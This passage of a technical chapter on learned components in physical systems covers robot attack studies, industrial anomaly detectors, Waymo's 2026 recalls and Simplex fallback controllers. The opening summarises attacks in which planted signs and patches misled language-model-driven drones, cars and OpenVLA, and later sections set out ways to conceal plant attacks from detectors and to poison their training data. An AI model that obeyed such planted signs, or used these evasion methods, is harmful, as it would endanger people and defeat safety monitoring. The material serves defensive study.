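One robot design has three layers. The top layer chooses the goal that best fits the instruction, the planner finds the most efficient path to that goal, and the controller follows the path. Each layer can work correctly while the robot does something dangerous, because the lower layers receive the goal without the reasoning and uncertainty behind it. For example, an order to grasp a fragile glass quickly makes sense, but the glass may slip because the required acceleration exceeds what friction can hold.

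The sign attacks fit this account only in part. The flight controller worked correctly when it flew the drone to the wrong roof, but the model in the top layer had failed by treating a sign as an instruction. That is a language-model failure with a physical result, and Ma and colleagues themselves discuss CHAI and the patches under language-model vulnerabilities. The robotic car results also point to the model, since signs succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and about half the time against InternVL with the same car and task.

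The mismatch argument fits the patch attacks even less well. A vision-language-action model maps images to actions in one network, so there is no separate planner to lose information. The cameras also correctly recorded signs and patches that were really there.

The claim that errors grow over time is harder to test, because OpenVLA fails long tasks more often even without an added patch. With the patch from Wang, Han and colleagues, it failed 87 per cent of simulated long tasks and 74 per cent of short ones that involved placing objects. In Han and colleagues' tests of the same task groups with nothing added, it failed 46 per cent of the long tasks and 15 per cent of the short ones. If those rates apply here, the patch caused failures in about 75 per cent of the long runs that would otherwise have succeeded and 69 per cent of the short ones, which is a small difference on which to base a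 general claim.

The argument is strongest for cases like the glass, where the model understands the instruction correctly and there is no attacker. None of these attacks tests such cases. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which language models produced sensible plans with serious physical hazards, but they don't estimate how common such failures are compared with the others.

Their warning about defences has better support. A controller that keeps a robot stable and within its speed limits can't correct a wrong goal, and the drone in the landing test could fly perfectly and still land on the debris. A separate sensor can sometimes prevent the harm, for example by detecting obstacles on the roof and stopping the landing. It would not help the drone searching for a police car, which can follow the wrong car without breaking any physical safety limit. Only a check on the goal itself would catch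 that mistake.

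## Learned attack detectors and what they miss

An anomaly detector compares each reading with a prediction. An engineer can write an equation for this prediction in a few minutes for one tank, but a treatment plant has dozens of sensors, pumps and valves that affect one another. A learned detector fits its prediction, or the alarm rule itself, to logged data. This saves most of the engineering work, but published scores often overstate how well such a detector would perform in a working plant.

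### Supervised and reconstruction detectors

A supervised detector learns from records labelled "normal" or "attack". It may be a neural network or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Training it requires recordings of attacks, which few plants have.

A reconstruction detector learns only from normal operation. The usual design is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. From normal data it learns which readings go together, such as a running pump and a flow in the pipe behind it. It then reproduces familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The alarm score is the average squared error over all n signals:

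ε(t) = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ(t) − ŷᵢ(t))²

Here yᵢ is the reading of signal i and ŷᵢ is the network's reproduction of it. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) studied a typical detector of this kind in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. The detector sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on the training data and averages the score over several time steps to reduce false alarms.

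The tank's residual compared a reading with a prediction made from earlier data. An autoencoder receives the reading it has to check, so a network that copies its input too well will reproduce an attack as accurately as normal operation.

Researchers score both types by recall, the share of attack samples that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

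### The SWaT and WADI testbeds

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) is a scaled-down industrial plant that produces 5 gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues, who recorded its best-known dataset. The plant's six stages run from the raw-water tank through ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to distribution. The dataset covers 51 signals, from 25 sensors and 26 actuators.

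The plant ran for 11 days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. Some attacks aimed to empty a tank or make it overflow, and others to burst pipes. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41 attacks, although many papers count 36. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025), 53,900 of the attack file's 449,919 one-second records, or 12 per cent, belong to an attack.

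The same university's Water Distribution testbed (WADI) is larger. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDI)* page, its dataset covers 123 sensors and actuators over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. SUTD later removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable. Researchers also use different sets of signals. Erba and colleagues used 82, and *Position* (2024) ran its tests once with 112 and once with 127. A third dataset, BATADAL, comes from a detection contest and contains simulated data from a town's water network, with 43 signals and 14 attacks.

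### Attacks left out of training

Studies of supervised detectors often report detection rates above 99 per cent, but usually for the types of attack the detectors were trained on. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested three published detectors (a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network) on unfamiliar attacks. It used network traffic from a small gas-pipeline system with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22 per cent of the 274,628 packets belonged to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories. The researchers left one type or category out of training and measured how much of it each detector still found.

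Detection fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 per cent for some attack types, and could be even lower for whole categories of attack. The random forest detected 97.8 per cent of false parameter commands when its training data included them and 2.2 per cent when it did not.

The random forest and the neural network still caught almost every packet in one attack category that was missing from their training data, because those packets contained instruction codes that normal traffic never used. A list of permitted codes would probably have caught them too. In another category, two attack types sent absurd pressure values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and a third sent values mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52. The detectors caught the absurd values without training on them, but their detection of the plausible ones fell sharply.

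A second experiment shows that the detectors had learned little about the plant. A random forest trained on only one category of false readings detected 55.0 per cent of a related category. Adding five more categories to the training data, so that only the related one was left out, raised this to just 55.8 per cent. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly learned signatures of known attacks.

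The test covered one small system and three detectors. The researchers also tried to rebuild the detectors from four other recent papers but could not reproduce the reported results, so a wider test would have been difficult.

Mustafa and colleagues tried to fill the gap with artificial attacks, which they made by altering copies of SWaT's attack records. They trained detectors on these copies and normal data, then tested them on the original attack records. The best detector reached 95 per cent accuracy but found only 63 per cent of the attack samples. The test attacks were not really new to the detectors, since the researchers had made the training attacks from them.

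### False readings that match the learned pattern

A reconstruction detector trains without examples of attacks, so it is not limited to detecting known ones. It relies on correlations between signals, which an attacker can also learn.

Erba and colleagues tested three ways for an attacker who has already disturbed the plant to hide this by altering the readings sent to the operators' computer. The first is to replay old readings. In the second, the attacker knows the detector and adjusts the readings until the alarm score is low enough. In the third, the attacker does not know the detector but has recorded normal operation, and trains another autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall.

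| Signals altered | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Any | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Any | Adjusted to the known detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Any | Attacker's autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those on one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those on one controller | Adjusted to the known detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those on one controller | Attacker's autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

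Replaying earlier sensor readings hides an attack well when the attacker controls every signal. When the attacker controls only some of them, replay can make the attack easier to detect, because a replayed tank level, for example, may not match the pump's current state. Erba and colleagues report that replay on the BATADAL dataset raised the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95 per cent of the signals. Recall stayed above its original level until the attacker could replay about 40 of the 43 signals, but a smaller set can be enough to lower it if the signals are chosen well. Replaying one controller's signals cut recall on the same dataset to 0.36, and replaying three or more well-chosen signals also lowered recall on WADI.

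The other two methods succeed because the altered readings agree with one another, as they do when false data goes undetected in a power grid. The grid attacker needs the matrix H, whereas this attacker can estimate the correlations from recordings. On WADI, 16 hours of normal data were enough for the attacker's autoencoder to cut detection recall to 0.24.

An attacker who knew the detector could cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of 82 signals. The averaging in the alarm score helps explain this, because a few badly reproduced signals can account for most of the score, and correcting them may bring the average below the threshold. In a live trial on the testbed, both adaptive methods hid all five test manipulations when the attacker could alter every reading.

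Recall here is the share of attack samples that the detector flags. With a recall of 0.12, operators might still notice more than 12 per cent of attacks, since one alarm during a long attack might be enough to alert them. But they would have far fewer true alarms to tell apart from false ones.

### Attacks in the training data

Training a detector to recognise normal operation from old logs relies on the assumption that nobody was attacking the plant when the logs were recorded. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 detectors performed on SWaT when that assumption was false. They added attack records to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of it. In some runs they chose the attack records at random, and in others they chose those closest to the average normal record. They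 also added noise to normal records, which had little effect at the one noise level they used.

| Detector | How it judges a record | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Density compared with that around 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
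| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 successive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstruction from a few linear combinations | 0.813 | 0.045 |
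| HBOS | A histogram for each signal | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The three detectors whose performance fell most all classify a record by its nearest neighbours in the training data. KNN, for example, raises an alarm when the fifth-nearest training record is far away. It trained on 50,000 records, so adding 1 per cent means roughly 500 attack records, or about 14 for each of 36 attacks. Five of these near a later attack record are enough to make it look normal. When the added records were chosen at random, this 1 per cent was enough to cut KNN's F1 from 0.848 to 0.335. PCA summarises the entire training set, and a few hundred attack records hardly change the summary.

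The comparison probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so a planted record and a test record could come from the same attack, seconds apart. Traces of an old attack would hide a repeat of it much better than they would hide a different attack. But the researchers also made the test easier for the detectors by setting every threshold with clean, labelled data, which a plant that had unknowingly logged an attack as normal might not have.

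The most stable detectors missed more attacks when the training data was clean. The isolation forest missed 42 per cent of attack samples and PCA 31 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for LOF. But PCA's worst F1 was about 0.77, while LOF's was about 0.22, so an operator who can't be sure the training logs are clean has good reason to prefer PCA.

### How scoring inflates results

Many papers on detectors for time series use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any sample in an attack, the rule counts every sample of that attack as found. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the rationale, which is that an operator can examine the whole episode after a single alarm. The paper also describes stricter variants, including one that counts an attack as found only if the detector flags it soon after it starts.

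The trouble is that random alarms will hit almost any long attack. If a detector flags 1 per cent of seconds at random, the chance that it flags at least one second of a 600-second attack is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.998

Suppose attacks of this length make up 12 per cent of the data, as attacks do in SWaT. The random detector then gets these scores:

| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
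| Each second separately | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

Real datasets give similar results. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports adjusted F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.85 for a random detector on three other benchmarks. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues found that random scores could match the best published methods with the adjustment. They also found that even without the adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods.

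One remedy is to credit the whole attack only if the detector flags at least a set share of it. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the random detector would need 120 alarms in 600 seconds, but it produces six on average. Lyu (2026) tested this and other replacement measures in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. In a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one under any of them. But the best of 41 random attempts came within 10 per cent of the best real detector on 98 per cent of the 250 main test series when scored by affiliation F1. It did so on only 8 per cent when scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Researchers who report only their best run can therefore still inflate some of the newer scores.

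*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted scores alongside stricter measures. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

The choice of positive class can be just as misleading. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, a random forest labelled every SWaT record as normal, so it found no attacks, but its accuracy was still 88 per cent. Its F1 was 0.94 because the researchers had treated "normal" as the positive class.

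### False alarms in a working plant

At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means about 86 false alarms a day, but grouping neighbouring alarms into episodes lowers the count. During seven quiet hours on WADI, Erba and colleagues' detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, or about seven a day.

Test data also make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a real plant, where attacks are far rarer. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) set their detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of normal samples. On SWaT, it finds 77 per cent of attack samples with 91 per cent precision. At the same rates, in a plant with one ten-hour attack a year, it would flag 7.7 hours of the attack and about 88 hours of normal operation, for a precision of 8 per cent.

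### Combining physics with learning

The detector that Kreso and colleagues built is one of several that combine learning with a model of the plant. They fit a linear model to normal logs and use a Kalman filter to compute residuals. Then they compare the last 60 residuals with the usual ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single sensor with normally distributed residuals, this has a closed form:

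D = ½ × [s²/σ² − 1 + m²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²)]

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the recent residuals, and σ is their usual standard deviation. If σ is 2 millimetres, a steady offset of 3 millimetres with the usual standard deviation gives D = 1.13. Residuals that average zero but have half the usual standard deviation give D = 0.32, so false readings that are too smooth also raise the score. With many sensors, the full formula also gives a higher score when two of them stop varying together.

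The new detector's F1 score was 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, compared with 0.825 and 0.602 for TranAD, the best neural network in the comparison. In one slow attack on a water level, the new detector raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88 seconds. On a desktop processor, the new detector took 0.12 milliseconds for each decision and TranAD took 75 milliseconds, a difference that matters for the small computers found in many plants.

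The speed advantage is more convincing than the small gain in F1. Kreso and colleagues don't say whether they used point adjustment, and scores for the same method vary widely between papers. Their paper lists an F1 of 0.542 on WADI for the USAD network, but according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, USAD's inventors reported 0.2328.

They also tested only the attacks in the datasets, not an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it. The 800-millimetre tank illustrates what such an attacker could do. With one sensor, 60 independent residuals and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold for D is about 0.08. An attacker who keeps the usual spread can then hold an offset of 0.78 millimetres without an alarm. If the detector predicts each reading from the previous one, the tank still overflows, but after a little over four hours instead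 of the 67 minutes it took against the cumulative-sum detector with an allowance of 3 millimetres.

*PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write the physical checks. The model received a description of the plant and tools for testing each proposed check on normal data. A typical check compares a pump's flow with the pressure rise across it, or a tank's change in level with its inflow and outflow. The finished detector has about twenty such formulas and runs without the language model.

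On BATADAL's test attacks, the language model's physical checks had an average F1 of 0.878 over five design sessions, compared with 0.504 for the best of six conventional detectors. The difference was largest for four attacks that replayed or shifted some of the readings. The checks kept the alarm on for 82 to 99 per cent of each of these attacks, while no conventional detector exceeded 36 per cent. F1 fell by 0.28 when the model had to write checks without testing them on data. It was 0.858 when the model had the data but the signal names were anonymous, so testing the checks mattered more than knowing the plant.

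The detector flagged only 19 per cent of one attack. The attack altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the operators stayed within its normal band.

Physical checks depend on where the sensors are. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites an audit in which rules extracted from SWaT's data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks, partly because some attacks targeted stages without meters. *SRLR* (2025) recovers a plant's control logic from data as readable formulas, but it needs a further step to tell an attack from a data fault.

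Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to forge every reading in each violated check, including readings from well beyond the part under attack. That is plausible for an attacker who controls a few signals and replays old data. They did not test an attacker who has the list of checks and chooses false readings to satisfy it, although an intruder could read the formulas as easily as an engineer can. Urbina and colleagues included such an attacker in their tests of water acidity.

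## Novel conditions without an attacker

Weather, roadworks and worn machinery can cause errors in a learned component without any attacker. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in operation.

### Why a network can be wrong and confident

A classifier's confidence usually depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between two labels, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Suppose a small model uses vibration v, in millimetres a second, to judge whether a pump is worn. All its training examples lie between 1 and 3, and it has learned this rule:

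P(worn) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = 4(v − 2)

At v = 3, the edge of the data, the model gives a 98 per cent probability that the pump is worn. If a loose sensor cable then produces a reading of 8, s rises to 24 and the model gives a probability of about one in 26 billion that the pump is healthy, even though the pump may be fine.

The model has only two labels, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't output "neither". Large neural networks often have the same problem, because their scores tend to keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Engineers can adjust a network so that its predictions at 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten, but this holds only for data similar to what they used for the adjustment.

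### Three kinds of change

The data a component learns from have two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here x is the input and y is the correct response. The term p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y | x) describes which response is correct for it, and either can change.

| Change | In the water tank | On the road | Can a check on the inputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Ice on the level sensor gives a signal unlike any in the logs | Water spouts from a manhole | Often |
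| Familiar input, different correct response | A new valve admits twice as much water | Black ice looks like a wet road but needs a longer braking distance | No |
| Familiar parts in a new combination | The valve is open and the pump is off, but the level falls | Patrol cars weave across open lanes to slow the traffic | Only if it checks the parts together |

With the new valve, every level reading looks normal, so a check on the inputs finds nothing. The residual does show the change, because with the pump off the old model predicts a rise of 20 millimetres a minute and the level rises by 40. A car on black ice can likewise compare its actual deceleration with the predicted value, but only after it has started to brake.

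A new combination is strictly a kind of unfamiliar input, since p(x) covers the whole input. In practice it is a separate case because there are so many combinations. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as "cones present" and "police car present", can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a million recorded scenes can't contain them all, even if each feature is common.

### How the loop compounds an error

The drift that affects imitation-trained controllers, where one steering error leads to the next, does not show up in a test on recorded data, because there a wrong output has no effect on the next input. Suppose a controller has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it remains in familiar states. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where every later command is wrong too. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong commands is then at most

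ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per command and a drive of T = 100 commands, a test on recordings would show 0.1 wrong commands on average, while the closed loop could produce about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of errors on recordings and roughly quadruples the number in the closed loop.

The worst case assumes that the controller never recovers. If it always returns to familiar states within six steps, the expected number is at most 0.6. Training on recoveries therefore helps, and so does slowing down, because the car can then make more decisions before the next hazard.

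### Detecting unfamiliar input

One common detector measures how far an input lies from the training data, taking into account which features normally vary together. For two features it computes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the features' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. In the tank, a could be the inflow and b the rate at which the level rises, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, D² is 4.2. If the inflow is 2 above and the rise 2 below, D² is 80, although neither value is remarkable alone. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 1 per cent of ordinary records have a D² above 9.2.

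For images, engineers usually apply this distance measure to the values a network computes internally, because distances between raw pixels mean little. Another method trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. However, the networks may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous. A car in an unusual colour may trigger the novelty detector even though the driving software handles it well, and a familiar scene can still lead to a crash. To be useful in a closed loop, the alarm must come early enough to prevent a failure.

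A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 77 metres to stop. An alarm two seconds before the car reaches a line of cones leaves only 56 metres, too little for a full stop, yet it would still count as a success in a simple tally of detections. False alarms are as much of a problem as in a water plant. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means 36 an hour. The designer can require several flagged frames in a row, but this shortens the warning. It also removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because successive frames look alike.

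### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a component's past errors to bound its next error. It works with any model, including a neural network whose confidence scores are unreliable.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. Engineers collect 99 new cases that played no part in training, measure the error in each and sort the errors by size. For a target of 90 per cent, they use the error at position

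k = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres and the network now estimates 30 metres, the interval runs from 28.2 to 31.8 metres.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it ranks between 91 and 100, which has a probability of 10 per cent. This argument requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

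The same method can set the threshold of a novelty detector. Engineers record the highest score in each of 99 normal drives and use the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold, so that about 10 per cent of new normal drives raise an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. To limit those, the engineers would need a similar collection of failures.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1 per cent of drives take place in floods and the interval is wrong in every one, 90.9 per cent coverage elsewhere still gives 90 per cent overall. Stricter targets need more data. With 99 errors, the bound for a 99 per cent target is the largest error, and a 99.9 per cent target has no finite bound. A finite bound at 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 cases, and 999 frames from one drive would not be enough because they are nearly identical.

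Novel conditions break the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. An attacker, who can pick the cases with the largest errors, also breaks it. The control loop can break it too, because a car that brakes in response to a wide interval will meet different situations from the cars that supplied the calibration data. Adaptive versions widen the interval after each miss and can restore average coverage in the long run, but they respond to a change only after a miss, which may be too late for a hazard such as a flooded road.

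### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had well-documented trouble with novel conditions. It must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Because Waymo owns all its cars, a "recall" usually means that it changes their software or limits where they drive.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might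 be inside one.

Waymo's next recall filing lists eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

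The three cars of 9 November are almost certainly the three that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the entry to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported on 17 November that it happened the previous week, which fits 9 November better. The update was therefore probably already in place when the cars drove in.

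A day after the Burlingame entry, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into active construction zones were an imminent hazard to the public and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

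Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter reports that rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist at the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no permanent remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries related to closed lanes. The other recall concerns police and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions,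 but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

### Floods in San Francisco

Earlier in the year, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car had also come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, according to Quartz (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised flood risk.

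On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another car was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in the incident register The Machine Record. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the service at about 11 a.m.

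*SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed with the city to pause service on 23 November, ahead of the next storm's rain and unusually high tides. A weather forecast is a crude novelty detector, but it gives hours of warning, while a camera may give seconds.

The April car failed by continuing to drive. The Oak Street car's failure was to stop, which probably protected the car but made the traffic jam worse. No single rule for handling unfamiliar water would work on both roads.

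### Which part failed

The April flood is the only one of these cases where the public record points clearly to the stage that failed. The car detected the water, so the mistake was the decision to continue.

In its filing, Waymo attributes the May freeway entries to wrongly prioritising other hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error. The June update changed both planning and perception, so the later failures don't show which had been at fault. Wilkins quotes a description of the November defect that also covers both: "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

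Even less is public about the other November events. The car on Interstate 280 may not have identified the patrol cars, or it may have identified them and treated them as slow traffic to overtake. The second explanation would mean that familiar parts appeared in a new combination, but that is a guess. The Oak Street car may have misjudged the water, or it may have stopped as designed and found no safe way out. The recall filings do not establish that a learned component was responsible in any of these cases. A hand-written rule that ranks hazards in the wrong order could also send a car between the cones.

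### A good average and a rare condition

These events are a small part of Waymo's driving. Waymo analysed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

The closed-lane entries don't contradict that figure. None of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision, so they wouldn't add to a count of injury crashes, even if the cars came close to a work crew. They also happened after the period the analysis covers.

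Even a condition that does cause crashes can disappear in an average. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere. A driverless fleet has 0.17 on ordinary roads, but 10 in a condition that accounts for a thousandth of its miles. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.18

That is 82 per cent below the human rate, although the fleet is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in the rare condition. All the numbers in this example except the 82 per cent are invented. A passenger choosing a taxi for an ordinary trip can reasonably go by the average, but the rate in closed lanes is more useful to a road worker behind the cones, as it was to the DMV.

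### One version of the software in every car

Cars with the same software share its weaknesses, whereas human drivers differ in experience and habits, so a layout that confuses one driver may not confuse the next. Suppose 100 cars pass a closure each night and each has a 5 per cent chance of entering it. If their errors are independent, about five enter on a typical night, and the chance of 20 or more is roughly one in ten million. If instead one layout in twenty confuses the software in every car, all 100 enter on some nights and none enter on most. Both cases average five cars a night, but a road crew can prepare for five more easily than for 100.

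Waymo's events came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven cars on 18 May and three on 9 November. Shared software would produce this pattern. But the filings don't give the number of cars that passed the same closures correctly, so the clusters can't show how strongly the errors were linked. An outside event can also affect many cars at once, as when a blackout in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars in December 2025.

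An operator can apply one lesson to every car in its fleet faster than a driving school could retrain thousands of people. Waymo applied the April flood restrictions to all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident, and its June freeway update took two weeks.

A bad update spreads just as quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers cars that passed stopped school buses. The recalled software starts with a release of 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after installation finished.

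That majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because the period after the correction was about four times as long as the period between the August release and the correction. Even if the correction halved the daily rate of incidents, most of them would still have come after it. NHTSA would need to know how many buses the cars met in each period to judge the correction's effect.

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first. This works well for faults that appear every day. But if confusing lane closures turn up only a few times a month, the first cars may not encounter any before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

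## Fallback, recovery and human help

No detector catches every attack, and training data can't cover every situation, so engineers also have to plan for times when the system may not be working properly. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a safe stop, manual operation by a crew or a remote operator. A fallback that works for one machine can fail when hundreds need it at once.

### The Simplex design

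The Simplex architecture lets a system use a controller that nobody has proved safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and have since applied it to deep learning. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the plant in normal operation.
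- The trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough to test and verify thoroughly.
- The decision module checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe, and switches to it while it can.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the exact condition for the switch. A state is admissible if it meets every safety limit. It is recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on. The two differ because physical systems have inertia. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

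Suppose a learned controller runs the 800-millimetre tank, and the trusted controller simply shuts the valve. The open valve adds 20 millimetres a minute and takes four minutes to shut. If the engineers assume full flow until then and don't count on the pump, the water can rise 80 millimetres after the switch. The highest recoverable level is therefore 920 millimetres. The decision module checks once a minute, and the level can rise another 20 millimetres between checks, so the switch has to come earlier:

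switching level = 1,000 − 80 − 20 = 900 millimetres

The decision module can return control to the learned controller once the level has fallen. If it did so at 899 millimetres, control might switch back and forth every few minutes, so the engineers would choose a lower level, such as 850.

An abrupt handover can also jolt the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the two commands and shifting the weight gradually:

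u = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

Here u₁ is the high-performance controller's command, u₂ is the trusted controller's, and w falls from 1 to 0. But a mixture of two safe commands may be dangerous. A car can steer left or right around a parked lorry, but the average of the two takes it straight into the lorry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such blends are hard to certify, and that a safe switch depends on how well engineers can calculate the recoverable states. This calculation takes one subtraction for a tank but is much harder for a car on a wet bend.

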